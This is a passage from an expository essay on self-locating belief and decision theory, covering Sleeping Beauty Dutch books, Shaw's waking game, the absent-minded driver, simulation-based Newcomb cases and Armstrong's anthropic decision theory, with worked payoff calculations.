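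A thirder would have the same credences in the blue room, because each of the remaining outcomes contains just one blue awakening. Halfers who treat the present awakening as a random draw from the awakenings in the run would disagree, since half of the awakenings after Edge are green. Conitzer addresses this by adding one awakening after Heads and one after Tails, both in a third kind of room where Beauty has no choice to make. Every outcome then has two awakenings, and every version of halfing he knows of gives 1/2 to Heads and 1/2 to Edge.

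In another paper, Conitzer builds a Dutch book from the same difficulty. Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One fair coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second fair coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's. On Sunday the bookmaker sells her a ticket for $20 that pays $42 if the second coin lands Grey. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a ticket for $24 that pays $33 if the second coin landed Opposite. He offers nothing in a grey room.

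| Rooms on Monday and Tuesday | White, grey | White, black | Black, white | Black, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$22 | −$20 | −$20 | +$22 |
| Monday bet | −$24 | +$9 | +$9 | −$24 |
| Tuesday bet | no bet | +$9 | +$9 | no bet |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday ticket is worth $1 on average, so everyone buys it. When Beauty wakes in a white room, she can rule out the sequence of black followed by grey. Each of the other three sequences contains one white awakening, so halfers and thirders alike give each of them credence 1/3. Her credence in Opposite is therefore 2/3. To a causal decision theorist, the ticket is worth

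2/3 × $9 − 1/3 × $24 = −$2

and she refuses it. An evidential decision theorist expects to buy in the black room too if she buys now. In the Opposite case, she counts both gains:

2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4

She buys in both rooms and is certain to lose $2. The bookmaker meets Hitchcock's condition, since he needs to know only the colour of the room to choose his offer. She would accept even if he had told her his entire plan on Sunday.

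Her reasoning fails because it draws on a biased sample of black rooms. When she buys in the white room, she assumes that she also buys in the black one. She sees a black room in three sequences, and buying there loses money only in the sequence black followed by grey, which she has just ruled out. So when she evaluates her decision, she counts the gains that go with it in black rooms but not the loss.

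Briggs's proof assumes that Beauty always has the same information when she wakes, so it does not cover this case. Conitzer describes the case from a causal thirder's point of view. On that view, an evidential decision theorist wrongly counts an act's effects once for every awakening like the present one. A halfer makes the opposite mistake of not giving an outcome more credence for containing more awakenings that she can't distinguish from the present one. The mistakes cancel if the awakenings that are alike are exactly those she can't distinguish. White-room and black-room awakenings are alike but distinguishable, so the first mistake occurs without the second to cancel it.

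Adding an irrelevant detail to Beauty's original experiment can bring this about. In Michael Titelbaum's "Technicolor Beauty", a friend rolls a die to decide whether to show her red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. If she sees red, she can rule out the case in which the coin landed Heads and Monday's paper was blue. Three equally likely cases remain, so a halfer who only eliminates the cases her evidence excludes now has credence 1/3 in Heads. If she is also an evidential decision theorist, she still counts her winnings on both Tails days, because the colour of the paper gives her no reason to bet differently. She therefore values bets as an evidential thirder does, and she will also lose money on the bets Briggs devised against evidential thirders. Briggs counts this sensitivity to irrelevant information against halfing.

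An evidential decision theorist could escape the Dutch book by refusing to treat her choice in a white room as evidence about black rooms. Conitzer considers this unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too, unless we know of a relevant difference between the two sides. A brain scan might show that separate parts of Beauty's brain make her decisions in white and black rooms, but it could equally show that colour has no influence, and the Dutch book needs to work in only one such case. It also doesn't need perfect correlation. If buying now raises the probability that she buys in the other room by an amount d, her expected gain from the ticket is 6 + 6d − 8 dollars, so she buys whenever d is more than 1/3.

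Beauty could also avoid the problem by changing her credences. She could leave out the grey awakenings and treat her present awakening as a random draw from the white and black ones. In a white room, she would then have credence 1/2 in Opposite, value the ticket at 1/2 × $18 − 1/2 × $24 = −$3, and refuse it. But the only apparent reason to leave out the grey awakenings is that the bookmaker sells no tickets in the grey room, and her opinion about a coin should not depend on where he sells them.

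The same difficulty arises without memory loss. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two women who think alike and share a bank account, one waking in white rooms and the other in black. If both are evidential decision theorists, they buy the same tickets as Beauty and lose the same $2. He is more cautious about calling two people irrational for this than one, even though the women want the same thing and each would refuse to buy if she considered only her own ticket.

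### What the losses count against

In the two-box game with which Schwarz defended causal halfers, a pair of causal decision theorists lose $5 each, while a pair of evidential decision theorists gain an average of $5 each. But a causal decision theorist paired with an evidential one gains $15 on average. If she left her own box closed in the first pairing, she would lose $15 on average instead of $5. Her loss there is therefore due to her partner's choice, though Beauty's only possible partner is herself on another day.

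In reply to a commenter, Schwarz also argues that refusing the waking bet cannot be the rational choice for a causal halfer. If it were, a rational Beauty would know that she refuses on the other day too. Accepting now would then mean accepting only once, gaining $60 after Heads or losing $40 after Tails. With credence 1/2 in each, her expected gain is $10, so she should accept.

This defense is convincing if one grants both the credence and the decision theory, but it also weakens the case for inferring beliefs from policies. If a rational person can knowingly follow a worse policy than one she could have followed, we no longer have a strong reason to reject a credence because it leads her to a worse policy. An evidential decision theorist who accepts the bets in Conitzer's Dutch book cannot use the same defense, because she bought the ticket on the assumption that her choice in the other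 room would match this one.

Zhang rejects causal decision theory here partly because it normally applies where the factors outside our control are already in the past. If Beauty is asked on Monday, her Tuesday decision is still to come, and both halfers and thirders think that today is more likely to be Monday. But causal decision theory requires only that her present choice has no effect on her other choice. The drug ensures this even if today is Monday, because on Tuesday she will remember nothing that could influence her.

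Zhang also considers a version with 100 awakenings after Tails. He thinks this version should suit causal decision theory because Beauty is less likely to choose the same way every time. But a causal halfer who keeps accepting Hitchcock's waking bet would lose about $1,000 after Tails. A causal thirder would have credence 1/101 in Heads and refuse the bet. The case therefore counts against combining causal decision theory with a credence of 1/2 in Heads, but it cannot show which of the two to give up.

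Zhang takes these concerns to favour evidential decision theory, and with it a credence of 1/2 in Heads, but he does not answer Conitzer's Dutch book. This omission is more serious because he agrees that in Technicolor Beauty, Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/3 once she has seen the colour of the paper. With that credence, an evidential decision theorist accepts Briggs's bets against evidential thirders and loses money.

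One could also defend the evidential thirder. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) defends evidential decision theorists who update their beliefs on their own position in the world, including those who use the thirder's rule. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only Briggs's Sunday bet, because she can see that taking both bets would lose money. If she can't commit, she has to decide when she wakes, and by then she has reason to think Tails is more likely. DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to decide as though it were still Sunday.

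On this reply, Beauty can lose without being confused at any one moment. Her policy can also differ from what her belief alone would recommend, since if she commits herself on Sunday, she will refuse the waking bet even though her credence in Heads is still 1/3 when she wakes. The reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks a rational person's plans should stay consistent over time without a commitment to enforce them. DiGiovanni accepts that he cannot prove them wrong, but says that the Dutch book then adds little to a principle they already held.

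He also denies that refusing to update is a reliable remedy. It leads to the best policy only if the people in your epistemic situation are exactly those who choose as you do, and if you care about their winnings as much as your own. In Conitzer's Dutch book, the first condition fails because the rooms look different but lead to the same choice. DiGiovanni suggests that it can also fail because people in the same epistemic situation choose differently. Ten people enter a room with their eyes closed. If a fair coin lands Heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and if it lands Tails, all ten do. Suppose each person in a red jacket can take a deal that wins $7 after Heads and loses $1 after Tails. If they all take it, the group wins $7 or loses $10, for an average loss of $1.50.

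Someone who does not update on having a red jacket keeps credence 1/2 in Heads. Suppose she thinks that the others reason much as she does but may decide differently for unconscious reasons, so that her accepting goes with about five of the other nine accepting after Tails. She values the deal at

1/2 × $7 − 1/2 × $6 = 50 cents

even if she cares about everyone's money equally, and she takes it. Had she updated as a thirder does, her credence in Heads would have been 1/11 and she would have refused. So the credence that makes up for an evidential decision theorist's double counting in one case leaves her counting too little in another.

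DiGiovanni also objects more generally to choosing credences so that they lead to the best betting policy. Suppose Beauty is a thirder and a causal decision theorist, and on Saturday she reads a persuasive argument for evidential decision theory. If the best policy fixed her credence, she would have to wake on Monday with credence 1/2 in Heads instead of 1/3, even though the argument was about how to make decisions and did not mention the coin. If she were undecided between the two theories, she might have to choose a credence in between. If she stopped caring about what she wins on other days, it would have to change again. DiGiovanni calls this a bizarrely ad hoc way to form beliefs and knows of no other subject on which anyone would recommend it.

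## Games in which a wrong belief earns more

In some games, the credence that leads to the best policy is one that everybody agrees is wrong, and a person with the right credence earns less. These games count against a possible reply to DiGiovanni, that fitting credences to policies at least gives sensible answers. Conitzer came across such cases while replying to a game that seemed to refute thirders.

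### Shaw's Waking Game

The game comes from Shaw (2013), in *De se belief and rational choice*. If a fair coin lands Heads, Beauty wakes once, on Monday. If it lands Tails, she wakes four times, from Monday to Thursday. At each awakening she presses Left or Right and then forgets having done so. At the end she receives a single payment:

| Coin | What she pressed | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Left | $400 |
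| Heads | Right | $200 |
| Tails | Left on all four days | $100 |
| Tails | Right on all four days | $200 |
| Tails | Left on Monday, Right on at least one other day | $200 |
| Tails | Right on Monday, Left on at least one other day | $100 |

Always pressing Left pays $400 or $100, depending on how the coin lands, for an average of $250. Always pressing Right pays $200 either way, so Left is the better policy.

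Shaw doesn't allow Beauty to randomise. He also supposes that she has watched many other people play and is convinced that everybody presses the same button at every awakening. When she wakes, she therefore assumes that her other presses, if there are any, are either all Left or all Right. A thirder has credence 1/5 in each of the five possible awakenings. If she is also a causal decision theorist, she treats her other presses as fixed. Suppose they are all Left. Her expected payment is then

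Left: 1/5 × $400 + 1/5 × $100 + 3/5 × $100 = $160

Right: 1/5 × $200 + 1/5 × $100 + 3/5 × $200 = $180

where the three terms stand for Heads, Monday after Tails, and a later day after Tails. If her other presses are all Right, the same calculation gives $180 for Left and $200 for Right. Right is $20 better in both cases, so she presses it every time and gets $200 when she could have averaged $250.

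A halfer who follows causal decision theory does better. She has credence 1/2 in Heads and, if she divides the rest evenly, 1/8 in each of the Tails days. If her other presses are Left, she values Left at $250 and Right at $187.50. If they are Right, she values Left at $262.50 and Right at $200. She therefore always presses Left. A thirder who follows evidential decision theory would still press Right, because she would value Left at $160 and Right at $200. The best policy therefore seems to support a credence of 1/2.

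The causal thirder goes wrong because she counts one gain three times. Suppose the coin lands Tails and she presses Left every day. Switching to Right on just one day, whether Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday, would raise her payment by $100. Switching on all three days would also raise it by only $100, because a single Right is enough. But she gives each of those days as much weight as the Heads awakening, so in effect she compares a gain of $300 with the $200 she would lose after Heads. The game is not additive, so Conitzer's guarantee for causal thirders does not cover it.

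Shaw concludes that standard decision theory fails in special cases like Beauty's, and that rational choices in them sometimes don't depend on one's credences about one's own position. He thinks this casts doubt on many strategies for working out what those credences should be, and on how much the answer matters.

### The same loss without a coin

Conitzer replies to Shaw with a game called Three Awakenings, which has no coin in it. Beauty wakes on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, presses Left or Right each time, and forgets each awakening. Her payment depends only on how often she presses Right:

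| Presses of Right | Payment |
|---|---|
| None | $200 |
| One | $300 |
| Two | $0 |
| Three | $100 |

Halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about here. Beauty should have credence 1/3 in each day, and it hardly matters which day it is because the payment rules are the same for all three. Suppose again that she expects her other two presses to match each other. Pressing Right now gets her $300 instead of $200 if both are Left, and $100 instead of nothing if both are Right. A causal decision theorist therefore presses Right every time and receives $100, although pressing Left every time would have paid $200.

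She loses money because her payment depends on how her three presses combine, and without a memory she can't coordinate them. Her credences cannot be the cause. The causal thirder in Shaw's game has the same coordination problem, so her loss there is poor evidence against her credence.

Conitzer then adds a biased coin. It lands Heads 99% of the time, and Beauty plays Three Awakenings as before. In the remaining 1% of cases it lands Tails, and she simply gets $100 for each press of Left. She wakes three times either way, so everyone agrees that her credence in Heads should be 0.99. With that credence, she expects to gain

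0.99 × $100 − 0.01 × $100 = $98

by pressing Right instead of Left. She presses Right every time, for an average payment of $99. Now suppose she has somehow got the credences the wrong way round and is 99% confident of Tails. She expects to lose $98 by pressing Right, so she always presses Left. Her average payment is then

0.99 × $200 + 0.01 × $300 = $201

She earns more than twice as much if she holds a belief that plainly contradicts the evidence. Any credence in Heads below 1/2 would lead her to the better policy. So if we judged credences by whether they lead to the best policy, we would have to reject 0.99 and accept almost any credence below 1/2.

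Conitzer compares this to a roulette player who believes for no good reason that red comes up two thirds of the time, bets on it once, and wins. Nobody would say the win made the belief correct. But the player was lucky on one spin, whereas the mistaken Beauty would keep earning more in repeated play. Anyone who infers the correct belief from the best policy would treat her success as a sign that her credence is right.

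An opponent of causal decision theory will say that the games show a fault in that theory, not in the inference. An evidential decision theorist with the correct credence of 0.99 expects to press the same button every time, compares $201 with $99, and presses Left. Conitzer grants that this avoids his conclusion, and says that persuading a reader to give up causal decision theory might be a more significant result than the one he was after. He is not willing to give it up himself, though Zhang, who thinks it unsuitable for Beauty's problem, presumably would be. But evidential decision theorists also choose worse policies than they could, both in Conitzer's three-sided coin example and in another game that involves no memory loss.

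### Twenty players and a coloured ball

Twenty people play for a charity. The organisers flip a fair coin. If it lands Heads, they fill an urn with 18 green balls and 2 red ones, and if it lands Tails, they fill it with 2 green and 18 red. Everyone draws a ball, looks at it in private, and votes Yes or No in a secret ballot. The organisers count only the votes of people with green balls. If all those votes are Yes, the charity gains $1 for each green ball and loses $3 for each red one, a net gain of $12 after Heads and a net loss of $52 after Tails. Otherwise, no money changes hands.

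Suppose you draw a green ball. The chance of this was 18/20 after Heads and 2/20 after Tails, so your credence in Heads should rise from 1/2 to 9/10. This is ordinary learning from evidence, with no puzzle about which day it is or who you are. If you think of your vote as deciding the matter, voting Yes has an expected value for the charity of

9/10 × $12 − 1/10 × $52 = $5.60

But the other people with green balls can make the same calculation. If they all act on it, the charity gains $12 in half of the games and loses $52 in the other half, for an average loss of $20. The best policy is for everyone to vote No, which is what they would do if they ignored the color they drew and kept credence 1/2 in Heads.

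Even if the best voting policy suits a credence of 1/2 in Heads, players may not be right to keep that credence. Suppose a bystander offers each person with a green ball a private ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if the coin landed Heads. Over many games, nine out of ten such tickets win, so a player who still had credence 1/2 would turn down good bets. She should be willing to pay up to 90 cents for the ticket while still following the voting policy that suits a credence of 1/2. If we inferred her credence from her best policy, we would get 9/10 from the ticket and 1/2 from the vote.

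The two calculations for the charity differ because they count its gains and losses a different number of times. After Heads, 18 people have green balls, and each counts the whole $12 gain as the result of her own vote. After Tails, only two people count the $52 loss. The total across everyone with a green ball is a $216 gain after Heads and a $104 loss after Tails, although the charity receives the $12 or pays the $52 only once.

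An evidential decision theorist who updates on her ball will vote Yes if she expects the others with green balls to vote as she does, because she then values a Yes at exactly $5.60. So giving up causal decision theory does not protect the inference here. A causal decision theorist's vote depends on what she expects from the others. If each of them independently votes Yes with probability p when holding a green ball, her own Yes is worth

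10.8 × p¹⁷ − 5.2 × p

dollars to the charity, since 17 others must agree with her after Heads and only one after Tails. This is positive when p is above about 0.955. If she is certain that the rest will vote Yes, she should do so as well, even though the charity would be better off if they all voted No.

If the others always vote Yes, the charity does better on average when she votes Yes too. It loses $20 on average if she votes Yes and $22.80 if she votes No. Voting No blocks the deal only when she has a green ball, so the deal still goes through when she draws red. She draws red and the coin lands Heads in 1/20 of games, where the charity gains $12, and she draws red and it lands Tails in 9/20, where the charity loses $52. Voting No does worse because she gets the chance to block a good deal nine times as often as a bad one. A group of players can therefore be stuck on Yes even though everyone's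 credence is correct and everyone is voting sensibly given what the rest are doing.

### The absentminded driver

So far, the players could work out their credences before deciding what to do. Piccione and Rubinstein's absentminded driver, who cannot tell the two motorway exits apart, is unable to do so. He is in a bar late at night, planning his way home. The second exit takes him there, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0, and if he passes both he has to spend the night at a motel, which is worth 1. If he continues with probability p at each junction, his average payoff is

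4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. As Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* shows, he should therefore continue with probability 2/3, for an average payoff of 4/3. If he can't randomise, his best option is to always continue, for a payoff of 1.

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver seems to have a reason to abandon his plan as soon as he reaches a junction. Suppose he planned always to continue. He then thinks he is equally likely to be at either junction, so exiting has an expected payoff of 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, while continuing gives only 1. But if his plan is to exit, he can never get past the first junction, so he must be there now and ought to continue. Each plan therefore seems to give him a reason to switch to the other, though his wishes have not changed and he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction.

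Randomising does not make the conflict go away. On 300 trips with the plan of continuing with probability 2/3, he reaches the first junction 300 times and the second about 200 times. His credence that he is at the first should therefore be 3/5. More generally it should be 1/(1 + p), which is the thirder's rule applied to junctions. Suppose he now considers a new probability of continuing, x, to be used here and at any junction still to come. His expected payoff is

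3/5 × (4x − 3x²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3x)

His expected payoff is highest when x is 1/3, at 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps x at 2/3. But a driver who used 1/3 from the start would average only 1.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is any inconsistency. On their view, a driver at a junction can decide only what he does there. He cannot also decide what he does at the other junction, though he knows that he will reason in the same way when he gets to it. He should therefore keep the other choice fixed at 2/3 and ask whether he would gain by acting differently now. If he is at the first junction and continues, he will exit at the second with probability 1/3, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2 on average. His two options compare as follows:

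Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6

Since continuing and exiting have equal expected payoffs, he has no reason to depart from the plan. If he had planned to continue with a different probability p, the advantage of continuing would be (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). This is positive when p is below 2/3 and negative when p is above it, so his reasoning at the junction favors changing p in the same direction he would have chosen in the bar.

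A halfer would divide the probability of each trip equally among the junctions it passes through, which gives credence 1 − p/2 in being at the first. If he then reasoned as Aumann and his colleagues recommend, he would continue with probability 0.74 and average about 1.32, slightly less than 4/3. One attraction of his credence is that he values his situation at 4/3 throughout. Grove and Halpern point out that a driver with the thirder's credence values it at 4/3 in the bar but 1.6 at a junction, so on the road he would refuse an offer he had thought fair in the bar. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, accept this rise in the thirder's valuation, and hold that absentmindedness can change a person's probabilities even without new information.

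With either rule, the driver needs a policy before he can have a credence. This is legitimate, because how often he reaches the second junction depends on what he does at the first. But he can't work out the best policy from a fixed belief about where he is, and he can still go wrong if he lets the belief vary with the policy. Replacing 3/5 with 1/(1 + x) in the formula for a new plan gives (8x − 6x²)/(1 + x), which is highest when x is about 0.53. As a commenter on Wei Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* explains, this counts a trip through both junctions twice, although it pays only once. The evidential thirder made the same mistake with Beauty's tickets.

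Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, were not persuaded by the solution. They ask why the driver should assume that changing his mind at one junction is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances at the next. They also suggest a test in which he does control both. After working out what to do, he can either carry it out or replace his whole procedure with "continue with probability x", which then applies automatically at this junction and any later one. If his plan was to continue with probability 2/3, and he believes he would have kept to it at any earlier junction, he should switch to 1/3, which raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. The only plan he would never want to replace is to continue with probability 4/9, which averages just 1.19. Piccione and Rubinstein add that this plan fails other tests, and say they are still confused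 about how to resolve the paradox.

The case also remains difficult when the driver cannot randomise. If he plans always to exit, he knows that he is at the first junction. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), causal decision theory then recommends continuing once, because he would expect to exit at the next junction and get home. If he plans always to continue, he would rather exit. Neither plan is therefore stable, where a stable policy is one that a causal decision theorist has no reason to leave if she expects to follow it. When randomising is allowed, every game of this kind has at least one stable policy.

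Wei Dai asks why the driver should not simply recompute his bar-room plan at each junction and carry it out. Updateless decision theory recommends this, because it selects the policy with the best average payoff as calculated before the start. The driver gets his average of 4/3 without needing a credence about which junction he is at, but this leaves open what that credence should be.

### Randomising in Shaw's game

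Piccione and Rubinstein also studied games in which one person follows the same policy at every point where she acts. They proved that if she may randomise, every policy with the best ex ante payout is stable for a causal thirder. The result holds whether or not the game is additive, so it covers Shaw's game if we lift his ban on randomising.

If Beauty presses Right with probability of about 9% at each awakening, she averages about $252, slightly more than the $250 from always pressing Left. A causal thirder who expects to follow this policy is indifferent between the buttons each time she wakes, so she has no reason to abandon it. In Three Awakenings, pressing Right about 15% of the time averages about $221 and is also stable. The losses in both games therefore depend partly on Beauty being unable to randomize, which has nothing to do with her beliefs.

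However, always pressing Right is also stable in both games. A causal thirder who expects to press Right every time finds at each awakening that she would lose by pressing Left. Her credence is compatible with the best policy but does not lead her to it, much as the players with the green balls could be stuck on Yes.

### Choosing beliefs to fit the policy

This result assumes that the agent's choices affect her payout only through exact copies of herself or her own forgotten awakenings. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether it extends to other cases if one changes what the agent believes about her own position. ("CDT" is causal decision theory, and "anthropics" here means reasoning about where one is in the world.)

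The argument starts from Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A powerful predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because nothing she does now can change their contents, but the best policy is to take only the opaque one.

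Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent, and she has credence 1/2 that she is the simulation. If she is, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to fill it. Compared with taking both boxes, it is then worth

1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500

more to her. She can follow causal decision theory and still choose the best policy, because her belief about who she might be has changed.

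A predictor that is only 75% accurate could work by tossing a coin, then filling the box at random after Heads and running the simulation after Tails. The agent then chooses once after Heads and twice after Tails, as Beauty does. A thirder has credence 1/3 that she is the simulation and values taking only the opaque box at about $332,667 more than taking both. That is two thirds of the policy's ex ante advantage of $499,000, the same proportion as for the causal thirder's bets in the original experiment.

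The method is harder to apply when nobody is obviously running a simulation. In another of the paper's examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each has to decide whether to cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying against the other. Theodora takes a drug that makes her forget, and decides twice. If she defects either time, it counts against Dorothea, whose payoffs are:

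| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

The twins think similarly but not identically. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate at each awakening with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. The probability would be the same if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, followed the majority 5/6 of the time, and did the opposite otherwise. Theodora wakes twice, so there would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. By the thirder's rule, Dorothea should have credence 1/7 that she is the real one and 6/7 that she is part of her sister's deliberations.

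With these beliefs, the best policy, which is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, is stable for a causal decision theorist. But never cooperating is also stable, and so is cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy of all. Someone who already expected to follow the worst policy could therefore defend it with the same beliefs that make the best one defensible.

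Cooper and colleagues extend the method to every case in which the other party's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's policy, whether or not any simulations exist. They look for beliefs that justify good policies. As one reason for holding such beliefs, they suggest that whether you identify with something should perhaps depend only on how it functions. If a prediction will match your choice exactly, you might then treat it as an exact copy of yourself. They also require that the beliefs do not depend on how much the agent values the outcomes. This partly meets DiGiovanni's complaint, since it rules out Dorothea changing her opinion about who she is just because someone offers her a larger prize.

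It is still doubtful whether these numbers are beliefs in the ordinary sense, partly because each problem has infinitely many sets of them. If we suppose that Theodora runs a fourth simulation each time and ignores the result, Dorothea's credence that she is herself drops from 1/7 to 1/9, but exactly the same policies are stable. In a second version of the example, where a drug sometimes makes Dorothea choose at random, one of the paper's constructions gives her credence 1/3 in being herself and another gives 1/6. Both support the best policy, which is always to cooperate.

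If these were beliefs about where Dorothea is, at most one of them could be right, but neither her evidence nor the best policy determines which to prefer. The driver's credence also depends on his policy, but once that policy is fixed, he passes each junction a definite number of times in the long run, and even halfers and thirders agree on that number. There is no such number for Dorothea's simulations unless Theodora really runs them. If she does, and Dorothea knows how many there are, a credence of 1/7 is a reasonable response to the facts. Otherwise, it looks more like a way of getting a causal decision theorist to act well than an opinion about her situation.

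The method also has a limit. Cooper and colleagues show that if a tiny change in the agent's policy can abruptly change another party's behaviour, there is a problem in which no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the best policy stable for a causal decision theorist. Roughly, beliefs are reasonable if they meet two conditions. The agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of herself that has a chance of existing, and expect her choice to make that copy more likely to choose the same way. She must also give no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of arising. In such a problem, a causal decision theorist cannot infer any credence from the best policy.

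### A Beauty who cares only about now

Conitzer considers changing Beauty's preferences, rather than her beliefs, so that her actions directly reflect what she believes. His myopic Beauty cares so little about the future that tomorrow has no influence on her, but she is otherwise entirely rational. The experimenters give her a reward she can enjoy immediately, such as chocolate, as soon as she acts.

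Her preferences are then about herself at this moment. If she knew that she would wake on both days but get chocolate only on Tuesday, she would hope that today was Tuesday, even though she would get the same total amount of chocolate either way. Conitzer compares her to a person in an example by the philosopher Caspar Hare, who has forgotten his name after a train crash. He hopes that he is the other victim, B, when he hears that victim A will have painful surgery.

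Conitzer also requires the game to be additive, meaning that Beauty's actions on other days don't affect her present reward. It then doesn't matter whether she is a causal or an evidential decision theorist. Suppose she plays Conitzer's earlier game for chocolate instead of dollars, with three pieces for Left after Heads and two for Right after Tails. She counts only the chocolate she can get now, so an observer could tell from her choice whether she is a thirder, who presses Right, or a halfer, who presses Left.

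But the observer could not tell whether she had chosen well. Right earns more chocolate over a whole run, but this Beauty doesn't care about whole runs. To say which button is better for her now, we would first need to know what credence she should have in Heads. Conitzer suspects that assumptions this strict may make it impossible to construct an example that teaches us more than the versions without decisions. If the assumptions are too loose, we will draw conclusions that the games do not support, as Three Awakenings showed. He hopes at most for assumptions between these extremes, under which individually unconvincing pieces of evidence gradually add up in favour of one side.

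## Whose winnings are being maximised

Conitzer's myopic Beauty ignores what she will get on other days. Most betting arguments about self-locating belief instead assume that each bettor wants as much as possible for everybody in her position. This assumption is easy to overlook with the original Beauty, because the same person keeps the winnings from both Monday and Tuesday. The assumption is harder to justify when the bettors are different people.

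### Prisoners and emeralds

Bostrom's Dungeon has a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners all know this, and each has to guess the colour of his own cell. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias*, recommends a credence of 0.9 in blue. This recommendation applies the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from some class of observers.

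Bostrom first argues from the number of winners. If all the prisoners bet on blue, 90 of them win, but if they toss coins, only about 50 do. He admits that the argument is incomplete. A rule that matched every name to the correct colour, with red for Harry Smith, blue for Geraldine Truman, and so on, would produce a hundred winners, but the prisoners cannot tell it apart from the similar rules that do badly. A credence of 1 in blue would also produce 90 winners, but people who held it would accept a bet on blue at any odds.

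He therefore adds a collective Dutch book. Suppose all the prisoners have the same credence, which seems reasonable since they have the same evidence. If it is 0.95, each will pay 95 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if his cell is blue. A bookmaker who sells a ticket to every prisoner takes $95 and pays out $90, so the group is certain to lose $5. If their credence is 0.8, the bookmaker buys the same tickets from them at 80 cents each, and the group is certain to lose $10. The group avoids a certain loss only if the shared credence is 0.9.

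It is less clear that this protects any particular prisoner. When the tickets cost 95 cents, ninety prisoners gain 5 cents each, and the group loses money only because the other ten lose 95 cents each. A selfish prisoner should worry about this if he thinks he has a one in ten chance of being among the ten, but the argument was meant to establish that credence.

The philosopher John Leslie gives a similar example, which Bostrom quotes. Three people each receive an emerald in one century, and 5,000 others each receive one several centuries later. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. If everyone with an emerald bet on the earlier century, three would win and 5,000 would lose, so Leslie thinks you should bet on the later one. By Bostrom's rule, your credence in the later century should be 5,000/5,003, or about 99.9%. Here the two groups could never pool their winnings,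 because they live centuries apart.

Adlam asks why anyone who is not unusually altruistic should bet to maximise the whole group's winnings. One answer is that you have no alternative, because if everybody in your position is exactly like you, they will all bet as you do, and you can't devise a strategy that favours you over the rest. But even if everyone must follow the same strategy, there can be more than one goal for it to serve.

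### A coupon on Tails

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, starts from the agent's goal and uses no self-locating credence. He thinks Dutch book arguments for 1/3 rest on an unstated assumption about how much Beauty, at one awakening, cares about herself at the others. His theory uses only the agent's values, the connections between her choice and other people's, and the ordinary chances of the outcomes as an outsider would state them.

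Armstrong calls such a connection a linking, meaning a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents could make. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. Take two identical players in a prisoner's dilemma. If both believe that they will choose alike, both will cooperate, and so they do choose alike. If both believe that they will make opposite choices, both will defect, and their belief is false. An agent who follows Armstrong's theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility given that linking. His theory is therefore closely related to updateless decision theory. When the agents are not identical, the theory also needs a fair way to divide the gains from cooperation, which Armstrong does not supply.

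In one of his examples, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one copy of an agent after Heads and two after Tails. Each copy may pay x pounds for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. The copies are identical, so either all of them buy or none does. If they care about their total winnings, buying is worth

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

which is zero when x is 2/3. If they care about their average winnings, it is worth

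1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x

which is zero when x is 1/2. Copies who value the total will therefore pay up to about 67p, as if they were thirders, and copies who value the average will pay up to 50p, as if they were halfers. But both calculations use a chance of 1/2 for Tails, and neither requires an opinion about which copy one is. The choice between total and average mattered in the same way when Beauty was trying to minimise her errors.

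Nobody existed before the toss to make this plan. Armstrong therefore relies on the principle that agents with the same options, consequences and probabilities should choose alike, however their situation arose. The copies should then choose as they would if an original agent had planned for them. Beauty does exist on Sunday, so for her he needs only the principle that she can commit herself to a later choice. Maximising her total winnings also seems the natural goal, since she can spend both days' winnings on Wednesday. If she cared only about the average, winning twice would be no better than winning once.

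The price can change with the agent's values even when everything else stays the same. Suppose the copies also care about n bystanders who buy no coupons, and want the highest average over the whole population. The most they should pay is then

2(1 + n) / (4 + 3n)

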